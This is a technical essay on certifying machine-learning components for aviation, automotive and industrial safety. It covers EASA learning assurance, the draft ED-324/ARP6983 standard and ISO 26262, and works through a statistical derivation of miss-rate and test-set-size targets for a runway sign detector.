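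*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) says that machine learning can't satisfy two aspects of aviation standards, detailed tracing and structural coverage. It still proposes certifying Level D systems without new regulations, which is possible largely because DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or traceable detailed requirements at that level.

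### Two networks in place of the missing evidence

Dmitriev and colleagues couldn't meet every objective at Level C, so they used redundancy to justify the gaps. Two networks of different designs detect signs, and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. Different people developed the networks, using different programming languages and images from different flight simulators. The design requirements also call for different hardware. They argue that each network then needs to meet only Level D.

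They count five objectives as justified in this way. Four concern derived requirements, tracing and coverage. The fifth concerns how parts of the program pass data and control to each other, though they say conventional analysis could satisfy it.

The argument depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different people failed on the same difficult inputs. Two networks could likewise both misread a sign half covered by snow. The monitor compares the boxes that the networks draw around a sign by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. It accepts the result if this ratio is at least 0.32 and both networks read the sign the same way. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The availability figure doesn't show how many shared mistakes would get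 past the monitor.

EASA might not accept the lower level for each network either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not allow a lower level just because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system, and it will initially accept no machine-learning components at Levels A or B.

### Errors that developers know about

When a conventional program fails a test, developers can usually find the fault and correct it. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that under ISO 26262, every failure on the test set is serious at all four ASILs, because developers can eliminate any software error they know about. For hardware, a very low failure rate is acceptable, since nobody can eliminate random failures. The developers of a pedestrian detector know exactly which test images it gets wrong, as they would with conventional software, but they expect some errors to remain whatever they do, as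 with hardware.

If a detector gets 20 of 10,000 test images wrong, its developers might add those 20 to the training data and retrain it. The new network might get 17 of them right but get nine other images wrong that the old one got right, leaving 12 errors. The developers would also need new test images to replace the 20 used for training. In the lift program, by contrast, changing "more than 800 kg" to "800 kg or more" removes the fault and affects no other load.

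*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains why retraining has such wide effects. Training can produce many different sets of weights that perform about equally well, and retraining on the same data may produce a different set. Two networks can behave similarly but work very differently inside, which makes it hard to reuse the safety evidence for one when assessing the next.

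### How much of ISO 26262 still applied

Salay and colleagues also counted how many of the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units, would work for machine learning. They assumed developers would use machine learning only inside such units, because a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate parts to assess.

About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a set of weights. Other techniques, such as walk-throughs, needed adapting. Those that worked unchanged were mostly tests that do not depend on how a component works inside, such as trying values at the edges of the allowed range. The highly recommended techniques that still worked were mostly for the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful for the highest-risk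 functions.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki listed 83 methods and calculated how many would still apply despite two obstacles: the lack of a full specification and a design that people can't interpret. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Share of verification methods that still apply | Share of testing methods that still apply |
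|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the design | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but people can't interpret the design | 26% | 97% |

Both obstacles apply to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A method is usable only if neither obstacle rules it out, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain usable.

They then reviewed each of the standard's software requirements and found that 14 needed special treatment for machine learning. Three of these, on programming languages, coding guidelines and design principles, mostly didn't apply, and most of the rest could work with changes. They also proposed 12 new requirements, including ones on collecting data and checking why a test passed.

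These counts describe the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. A second edition was published in 2018, and ISO 21448, which covers the performance limits of sensors and algorithms, was published in 2022. Researchers have also developed methods for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. But the basic mismatch remained. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) still write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive features of machine learning.

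### What the standards committees concluded

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its first task was to find out where the existing standards fall short. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) reviews the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. EUROCAE describes the European counterpart, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021), as a gap analysis.

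Warwick writes in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the report concluded existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the conclusion more narrowly, saying that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. Their wording allows for keeping the existing methods and adding others. This is closer to the findings of Dmitriev and colleagues, who met 14 of their 23 objectives directly.

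Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace*, also conclude that the current standards do not directly apply. They reviewed 70 articles on uses of AI in aerospace and classed only three of the applications as hazardous. Many of the applications that were both complex and critical used computer vision, which is the hardest kind of task to specify.

For industry in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, sorts AI by technology class and usage level. The class depends on how far developers can show that the technology complies with existing safety standards. The usage level depends on the AI's final effect on the system. A network that makes a safety decision itself has a more direct effect than one that engineers use while designing a conventional safety system. The report compares the risk of different combinations of class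 and usage level.

According to the introduction to TR 5469, compliance is easier to show when engineers understand the scientific relationship between a function's inputs and outputs, because they can then have a transparent and sufficiently complete model to check. Compliance is much harder to show when the relationship is too complex to describe scientifically. The Collins altitude network is closer to the first case, and a pedestrian detector is closer to the second.

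ISO/IEC also reports that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. IEC 61508-3 grades the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Using a neural network to detect pedestrians is a different technique, so the grade doesn't determine whether a network may perform a safety function.

### What kind of failure a wrong output is

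A network with fixed weights gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". As with any other faulty program, a second copy of the network gets the same images wrong.

A network can also fail randomly, for example if a particle flips a bit in the memory that holds its weights. Engineers can treat this as an ordinary hardware failure.

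The IEC's definition of a systematic failure also requires a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or similar factors can remove, and this part is harder to apply. A sign detector might misread a snowy sign because its training data had too few snowy images, because the network is too small, or because of how thousands of other images shaped its weights. The developers may have made no identifiable mistake. Retraining is a design change and may remove this error, but it can't be expected to remove all such errors.

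The argument for a third category, performance insufficiency, starts from this difficulty. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, including, as Salay and Czarnecki explain, those caused by the performance limitations of sensors and algorithms. On this view, a misread sign is a performance insufficiency because the detector works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Requiring developers to remove every fault gives them no way to decide when to stop. If they accept that some errors will remain, they can ask how many are tolerable and whether a second sensor or a lower speed would compensate for them.

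Salay and colleagues give the main argument against a new category. Faults distinctive to machine learning, such as gaps in the training data or a badly chosen network structure, can only make the component give a wrong output for some inputs, which is how most software fails. They conclude that the existing analysis of failures applies. ISO/IEC likewise keeps the division between random hardware failures and systematic ones and extends the list of measures against systematic failures to suit AI.

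Conventional software also has performance limitations. The method for rejecting false readings on Qantas flight 72 worked as designed but wasn't good enough. Engineers already treat such a flaw as systematic, so a separate category for performance insufficiency would include many failures of conventional software.

The case against a third category is stronger. A wrong output from a fixed network is a systematic failure, and "performance insufficiency" describes how it came about. If engineers stopped calling it systematic, they could more easily make the mistake of multiplying the error rates of two identical detectors. But the label doesn't help them decide what to do about the 12 errors that remain after retraining. The existing software requirements are based on the assumption that developers can remove the errors they find, which doesn't hold for a pedestrian detector, whichever category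 its errors belong to.

All of this applies to networks that stay fixed in service. ISO/IEC warns that if a network keeps learning, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested.

### Models without a defined use

A runway-sign detector is designed for a specified set of airports, weather conditions and distances. A general-purpose model, such as one that answers questions on any subject, has no comparable limits. Khlaaf argues that this makes evaluating its safety intractable, because it has too many possible uses, each with its own risks.

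She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. She therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, based on an operational design domain. For AI in general, this domain would cover the application, the people involved and how they interact with the system, as well as physical conditions.

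A general-purpose model's probability of failure depends on its use, as the lift program's depended on the building, because every application has a different operational profile. The definition of a wrong answer also depends on the application. An invented detail may be welcome in a short story but dangerous in maintenance instructions. Many of these models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The formula for the probability of failure still works if the random numbers count as part of the input, but it can't give a single figure for all uses.

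Khlaaf also objects to analysing AI with techniques from hardware safety, such as fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers developed these for parts with known functions and measurable failure rates. She argues that the techniques miss failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system.

Her objection is stronger against treating a network's weights or layers as if they were parts that wear out than against using the same techniques to examine how people develop a model. ISO/IEC includes a process version of failure modes and effects analysis for training. Engineers could use it to ask, for example, what would happen if someone mislabelled a batch of signs or left out every image taken in fog.

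Khlaaf doesn't think rigorous development would be enough either. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so developers can follow every recommended technique and still not know how the model will behave. Machine learning doesn't yet have adequate equivalents of the techniques that give confidence in conventional software, such as static analysis and formal proof.

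She recommends a system-level risk assessment that combines each hazard's severity and likelihood. In one example, she rates a language model's biased text as critical in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, a band from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. But she leaves how to determine such likelihoods to future research. Engineers can use the definition of intended use to identify which failures to look for, but they still need evidence of how often those failures will happen.

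## Standards that apply process rigour to machine learning

Regulators have written development requirements for machine learning despite Khlaaf's doubts. The most detailed in aviation are in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper describes learning assurance, a set of requirements on data, training and model evaluation that replace those written for hand-coded software.

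EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and cope with new and disturbed inputs. A runway-sign detector can therefore meet this definition even if it misreads some signs, as long as its developers have corrected mistakes such as wrong labels or a type of weather missing from the training data, and have shown that the detector performs well enough.

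Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V because they work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because developers verify the model twice, once after training and again after turning it into a program for the aircraft's computer. The W shape came from a neural network project that EASA and the avionics company Daedalean finished with a report in March 2020.

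### Operating conditions and data

Since nobody can fully specify what a sign looks like, EASA asks developers to specify the conditions the detector will work in and the data they will use to build it, as well as what it must do.

They start with the operating conditions of the whole system, such as the airports and weather in which the aircraft will taxi. From these they work out the operational design domain of the machine-learning component, which adds details such as camera blur and contrast. The component's domain can be narrower than the system's. If the detector performs badly in heavy snow, its developers can exclude heavy snow from its domain, but the rest of the system must then recognise heavy snow and stay safe without the detector.

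The next requirements concern the data, including its origin, accuracy and labelling. EASA wants the data to be complete, meaning it covers the whole domain, and representative, meaning it has the same distribution as the inputs in service. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each.

The aims of matching the conditions in service and covering every combination of them can conflict. In Dmitriev and colleagues' runway-sign project, the conditions combined into 1,296 cells, 324 of them with snow. If one image in a hundred in service showed snow, a representative set of 10,000 images would have only about 100 snowy ones, so at least 224 of the snowy cells would be empty. A set with the same number of images in every cell would be 25% snow, so its overall error rate would not be the rate in service. Developers therefore need either two sets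 or a way of weighting the results.

Developers also divide the data into a training set for fitting the network's weights, a validation set for comparing different versions and a test set for the final check. In safety-related uses, the test set can't share any examples with the other two. If poor test results lead developers to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set.

EASA keeps traceability but applies it to data, so developers must be able to trace each dataset back to its source through every change they made. If the detector misread a sign, they could find out whether someone had mislabelled similar signs or cropped the images badly, but they still couldn't identify the weights responsible.

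### Training and checking the model

Before training, developers specify the network's structure, the training algorithm, the measure of error and the performance they expect. After training, they check the model's performance on the test set against the requirements. They add small disturbances, such as sensor noise, to see whether the answers change. They also test the model in fog and snow, on images from outside its domain and on images altered to fool it.

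Another check is that replacing a few training images or starting from different random weights does not produce a very different model. This partly addresses Salay and colleagues' concern that retraining can produce networks that behave similarly but work differently inside.

EASA also wants a "generalisation bound", a mathematical limit on how much worse a model could perform in service than in development. One formula it gives is:

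Gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit doesn't hold. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is by how many examples it can fit whatever their labels. If d is 10,000, N is one million and δ is 5%, the gap could be as large as 0.23. A detector that misread 0.1% of signs in training might then misread 23% in service. To reduce the limit to one percentage point, the developers would need about 1.2 billion training images.

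EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. Its alternative is to calculate the limit from a large test set, a method that doesn't depend on the network's complexity. The statistics are then the same as for any software tested on a sample of its inputs.

Finally, developers check that their tests were thorough. One criterion is to evaluate performance for every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. If this means every pair of values, the runway-sign domain has 166 pairs, such as snow with dusk or fog with long distance. One image covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all.

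Like MC/DC, this criterion reduces the number of tests needed but can miss faults. If the detector fails only on snowy signs seen from far away at dusk, a test set can cover every pair of conditions without including all three together.

### From trained model to aircraft computer

The trained model usually needs changes before it can run on an aircraft. Developers remove the parts used only for training, convert the model to another format and may store its weights less precisely to save memory. If the detector reports a sign when its score reaches 0.5, less precise weights could lower a score from 0.502 to 0.498, and the detector would miss that sign.

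The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to justify each change they make when converting a trained model to run on the target computer, and to repeat the performance, stability and robustness checks on the converted model. Developers follow existing software guidance to write the program that runs the model. They test the program on the target computer, then again with the sensors and other equipment it will be connected to. Existing hardware guidance covers many chips, but EASA expects to need new guidance for graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict.

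EASA doesn't match each step to a conventional objective. The table gives the closest counterparts.

| Learning assurance step | Closest conventional counterpart | Replaced or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain and data requirements | Write detailed software requirements | Partly replaced |
| Collect, label and trace data | Review requirements and trace them to code | Replaced for the model |
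| Specify and run the training | Design and code the program | Replaced for the model |
| Verify the trained model | Test against requirements, including abnormal inputs | Kept, with measures of performance added |
| Check that tests cover the domain | Measure structural coverage | Replaced for the model |
| Implement the model | Code and compile the program | Kept |
| Verify it on the target hardware | Test the program on the target hardware | Kept, with a comparison to the trained model added |

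Covering the domain, which replaces structural coverage, is the least exact of the replacements. Structural coverage can reveal code that no requirement calls for, but covering the domain can't reveal that a network depends on, for example, the colour of the grass behind a sign. EASA has separate objectives for explaining how a model produces its results, which are meant to help find such dependencies.

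### Error rates in the safety assessment

EASA repeats the usual position that engineers don't quantify software reliability, but it departs from this for machine learning. When a safety assessment needs numbers, the developers' performance measurements should give a cautious estimate of how often each of the component's failure modes will occur. EASA admits in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

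Developers of a sign detector would list its failure modes, such as missing a sign or reading the wrong letter, and estimate a probability for each. They would add a margin for worse performance in service, then work out how many errors later processing would catch. They would look for parts of the domain where errors are unusually common, and either improve the model there or restrict its use.

EASA takes a similar approach to redundancy, suggesting that engineers who rely on two independent components check that their errors are uncorrelated. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows why this check is worth doing, and it is easier for machine learning because the errors are common enough to compare.

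The assessment continues after the aircraft enters service, when operators and manufacturers must record data that would show whether performance is getting worse or the inputs no longer match those the developers assumed. If developers can't fully meet the learning assurance objectives, they may have to add protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup.

### The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

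EASA sets objectives but mostly leaves the methods to others. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that reported in 2021 on the gaps in existing standards has been writing a standard to fill them. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE International calls it ARP6983.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft treats a machine-learning component, which it calls a "machine learning constituent", as a single unit for assurance. The unit consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. It may contain several hardware and software items or be only part of one.

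For the sign detector, the unit could include the network, the program that crops the camera images and the program that discards doubtful answers. Developers could then set performance requirements for the final result instead of for the network alone. ARP4754 would still apply to the system around the unit, and DO-178C to conventional software.

The committee scales the objectives and required evidence to the component's effect on safety. The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. It also goes no higher than DAL C, so developers can't use it if the functional hazard assessment calls for a higher level.

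Under Dmitriev and colleagues' classification, the standard could therefore cover a sign detector that informs or warns pilots, but not one that guides an aircraft taxiing autonomously.

Air traffic equipment has its own assurance scales. The draft allows machine learning at software assurance level (SWAL) 2, which EASA's table places alongside DAL C, but EASA will initially accept it only at the less demanding SWAL 3 and 4. A developer could therefore follow the standard for a SWAL 2 tool for air traffic controllers and still not get EASA's approval.

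The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are planned for June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may have to work without them.

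### Correct models that make errors

According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is software, and so is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This seems to conflict with another statement in the slides, that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

If "correct" means right for every input, the statements contradict each other. A detector that misread one sign in a million would be incorrect, and nobody could qualify it, even if the threshold allowed a thousand times as many errors.

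They are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements and those requirements include a limit on errors. Suppose the detector is allowed to misread at most 1% of signs in its operational design domain. With fixed weights and a fixed distribution of inputs, it either meets this limit or doesn't. The committee probably meant this, since the slides also mention performance requirements set at system level.

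But this kind of correctness is harder to establish than the conventional kind. A single wrong answer proves that the lift program has a fault, but one misread sign is almost no evidence of whether the detector meets a 1% limit. If the detector misreads 5 signs out of 1,000, its observed error rate is 0.5%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1.05%, so the developers couldn't yet claim to have met the requirement. An authority must still decide whether the detector meets it, although the evidence can only make that more or less likely.

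A model can also become incorrect without changing. The same weights might meet the limit at three airports but not at a fourth, just as the lift program failed more often in the office tower.

An overall threshold can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a detector gets 12 of 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 0.12%. If all 12 are among the 60 images that show snow at night, the error rate in those conditions is 20%. Developers would therefore need separate limits for the conditions that matter to safety.

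The slides allow a correct model to have open problem reports, which are records of known faults. Developers of conventional software also deliver programs with known faults, but they explain why each one is acceptable. A network that gets 2,000 of a million test images wrong has too many errors to explain individually. The threshold in effect accepts them as a group, although nobody has examined the consequences of each one.

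The claim that a model is either correct or incorrect resembles the "1 or 0" answer that, according to Daniels and Tudor, engineers use to avoid giving software a failure rate. But the committee relies on thresholds, so developers do have to measure a failure rate. The draft therefore combines a numeric requirement for software with requirements for how people develop it.

### European and American policy in late 2026

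No binding European rules on learning assurance were in force by September 2026. EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can apply those objectives to individual certification projects. Werner, Christensen and colleagues wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

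EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. They cover AI that assists people or works with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical the AI's function can be and excludes adaptive learning from safety-related systems.

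Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that the effort spent on assurance should match the risk.

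The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It also intends to use industry standards, so any delay to ARP6983 affects the FAA as well as EASA.

An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It recommends developing new standards and certification processes specifically for AI and doing more research on real-time monitoring and how people interact with AI. These are research findings, not FAA policy.

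The report also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the AI during operation and a backup takes over if necessary. For example, if the sign detector failed to report a holding position sign, a conventional program could use the aircraft's satellite position and an airport map to stop it there. Safety would then depend less on how well the developers had trained the detector and more on whether the monitor worked and its map was right.

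### Standards for cars and industry

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers hazards from random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", a category close to the performance insufficiencies in ISO 21448. Its main requirement is an assurance argument, in which developers explain why the AI is safe enough and support each claim with evidence about data, design and testing.

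ISO/PAS 8800 relies on an argued safety case, whereas ISO 26262 has tables that grade techniques by ASIL, and ED-324 has objectives that depend on the DAL. But carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262, so the ASIL still determines how rigorously they develop the conventional software around a model. A pedestrian detector can therefore need both an argued safety case and techniques chosen by integrity level.

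For industry in general, ISO/IEC is developing the TS 22440 series, which builds on TR 5469. Experts from its AI committee and the IEC functional safety committee are writing it together. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system's mistakes, and AI tools that engineers use to develop safety functions.

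BSI describes the series as a guide to risks, methods and possible solutions. The description does not mention techniques graded by SIL or a compulsory safety case. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The choice between graded techniques and an argued case matters more for machine learning than for conventional software. Graded techniques rest on experience of what works, and engineers have little such experience with neural networks. An argued case depends less on that experience but carries the risk seen in the Nimrod safety case.

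### Evidence that learning assurance works

Nobody has yet shown that learning assurance leads to fewer dangerous errors. EASA acknowledges that it has limited operational experience with its guidance, and that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

The existing studies mostly examine whether developers can carry out the activities. EASA (2024) reports on MLEAP, a two-year research project that sought practical ways of meeting EASA's objectives. It assessed methods for checking data, generalisation and robustness on complex aviation examples. Werner and colleagues developed a procedure for defining an operational design domain and tried it on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of data. As evidence that the procedure worked, they reported that their domain was more detailed than others defined for the same use. More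 detail could help developers find gaps in their data, but the study did not measure whether it reduced errors.

The effect of learning assurance on error rates would be much easier to measure than the effect of process rigour on conventional software, because neural networks make errors often enough to count. If one detector misreads 1% of signs and another, developed under learning assurance, misreads 0.5%, testing each on about 4,700 images would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need several teams for each method, since one team might be better than another, but they wouldn't need years of operating data.

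Fewer errors in such an experiment would not necessarily mean less danger. A process could halve the number of misread signs by improving performance in good weather, without reducing errors at the holding positions where a mistake could cause a collision. Researchers would have to decide in advance which errors were dangerous and count those separately. They would also need test images from conditions the developers had not thought of, because a test set built from the developers' own domain would have the same omissions.

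### What the limit at Level C concedes

EASA says it set its limit at Level C because it has little experience with the new guidance and because nobody has yet found an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Methods for unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, are even less mature, so EASA will initially accept it only at Level D. The committee describes its own limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

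These reasons for caution are sensible, but they weaken the claim that more rigour can replace a failure rate. Developers of conventional software know which extra objectives they must meet to move from Level C to Level A, but nobody yet knows which extra activities would justify the higher levels for machine learning. Regulators therefore limit the harm a component can do, as well as regulating its development.

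EASA plans to reconsider the limit after gaining experience, but experience at Level C can only support a modest increase. By the 3/n rule, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year without failures would take one year to confirm the failure rate allowed for a major failure condition, the kind that leads to Level C. They would take 100 years for a hazardous condition and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one. If EASA eventually allows machine learning at Level A, it will have to rely mainly on engineering judgement about the development process, as it already does for conventional software.

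## Numeric performance targets for machine-learning components

For less severe failures, engineers may not need to rely as much on judgement. Developers of a machine-learning component measure its error rate before they release it, so assessors could compare that rate with a numeric limit, as they do for valves and sensors. Testing time is also much less of an obstacle when a component gets one image in ten wrong.

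Regulators have started to ask for this comparison. EASA wants developers to use performance measurements in their safety assessments but warns that the measured errors are only averages. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) calls for clear performance targets for AI components in their operating context, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

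Pai points out that EASA doesn't explain how to turn a quantitative safety objective for an aircraft into an acceptable error rate for a neural network. Researchers have proposed several methods. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the European Rotorcraft Forum, links the performance measures of a yes-or-no classifier to the ways it can fail. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), written with Leonardo Helicopters, covers networks that predict a number, such as a change in a helicopter's course. An output counts as a failure if its error exceeds a threshold, and the share of such outputs is the "exceedance rate". Converting this rate into a probability per flight hour remains future work.

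### From missed signs to missed images

Ganesh Pai of KBR, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated targets for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A neural network detects the sign in video from a forward-facing camera. The pilots also watch for signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

A fault tree divides this limit among the parts of the system and allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed warnings per flight to the machine-learning component. Pai assumes that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two No Entry signs, and therefore halves the component's limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

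The fault tree includes a probability of neural network failure but, as is usual in aviation, none for mistakes in the conventional program that issues the warning.

The network has little time to find a sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 metres a second. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft travels 46 metres before it starts braking and another 20 before it stops. The system looks for signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. In that time the network checks 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six.

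The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability p, and the images are independent, then:

P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. For seven missed images, it is 792. The table shows each term of the sum for two miss rates.

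| Images missed | p = 0.1 | p = 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 or more | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Sign missed** | **5.0 × 10⁻⁵** | **2.0 × 10⁻⁴** |

A network that misses 10% of images would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the target allows. At 12.4%, it would only just meet the target. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images in testing and 12.4% in service.

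These limits depend on the rule for confirming a sign. The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the target if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the system needed seven. An earlier assessment of a similar system allowed a miss rate of 19% with five detections. By the binomial formula, a system with those values would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice Pai's target.

A rule that confirms signs more easily also produces more false warnings. Pai leaves false warnings for future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the current requirements too optimistic.

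### Why the test needs 26,393 images

The generalisation error is a model's average error over all the inputs it could meet in service. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, this equals the probability of failure from the operational-profile formula. Pai proves this equality, which lets developers use results from machine-learning theory to estimate a failure probability.

Nobody can measure the generalisation error exactly, because that would take every image the camera might ever record. Developers measure the error rate on a test set instead. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is far from the true one:

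P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Here η is the number of independent test images and ε is the largest difference the developers can tolerate. A network that misses 10% of test images can miss at most 12.4% in service, a difference of 0.024. Pai halves this as a safety margin, which gives an ε of 0.012, and accepts a probability δ of one in 1,000 that the difference is larger. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for η gives:

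η = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

η = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 ÷ 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

The developers therefore need 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of these images, the developers can be 99.9% confident that it misses no more than 11.2% of images in service. By the binomial formula, it would then miss at most about one sign in 9,500.

Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of images η. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where test results vary the most. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number of images. For a miss rate near 10%, it would be about 6,800.

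The test images must be independent of each other, as well as new to the network and representative of conditions in service. If the developers took 26,393 images from 2,200 videos of aircraft approaching signs, those images might provide little more information than 2,200 independent ones would.

### When the images are not independent

The binomial formula has the same weakness as the earlier calculation for two hardware channels, because it multiplies probabilities as if each image were an independent chance to find the sign. The 12 images are about a tenth of a second apart and show the same sign in the same light, and the network is deterministic. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

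Suppose the network always succeeds or fails on all 12 images of a sign together. It still misses 10% of images, so it meets that limit. But it also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

The result could be even worse if the misses cluster. In 1,000 approaches the network checks 12,000 images and misses 1,200 of them. Seven misses in one approach are enough to lose a sign, so the network could lose up to 171 signs, or about 17%. It could miss no more than about one image in 8,600 if it had to meet the target however the misses clustered. Assuming independence therefore allows a miss rate about a thousand times higher.

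Weaker clustering of the misses can also cause a problem. Suppose one approach in 100 is into low sun, and the network misses 60% of images there and 9.5% otherwise. The overall miss rate for images is still 10%. But in low sun the system misses two signs in three, even if the images there are independent. Overall it misses one sign in 150, which is 33 times the target rate.

The assumption would be even more misleading for a stricter target. Under this assumption, the binomial formula implies that a network that misses 2% of images would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. If the network missed 1% of the images in a test of 38,000, Hoeffding's inequality would put its true miss rate below 2% with 99.9% confidence. Developers could then claim to have confirmed a limit of 10⁻⁹ with a few minutes of computation, whereas testing the system on signs would take about 3 billion of them.

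### Pai's defence of the calculation

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that this doesn't matter because the calculation only sets requirements. Developers would still have to verify the finished component with realistic, correlated images. One of the ten requirements is the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, so the final evidence would not depend on assuming independence.

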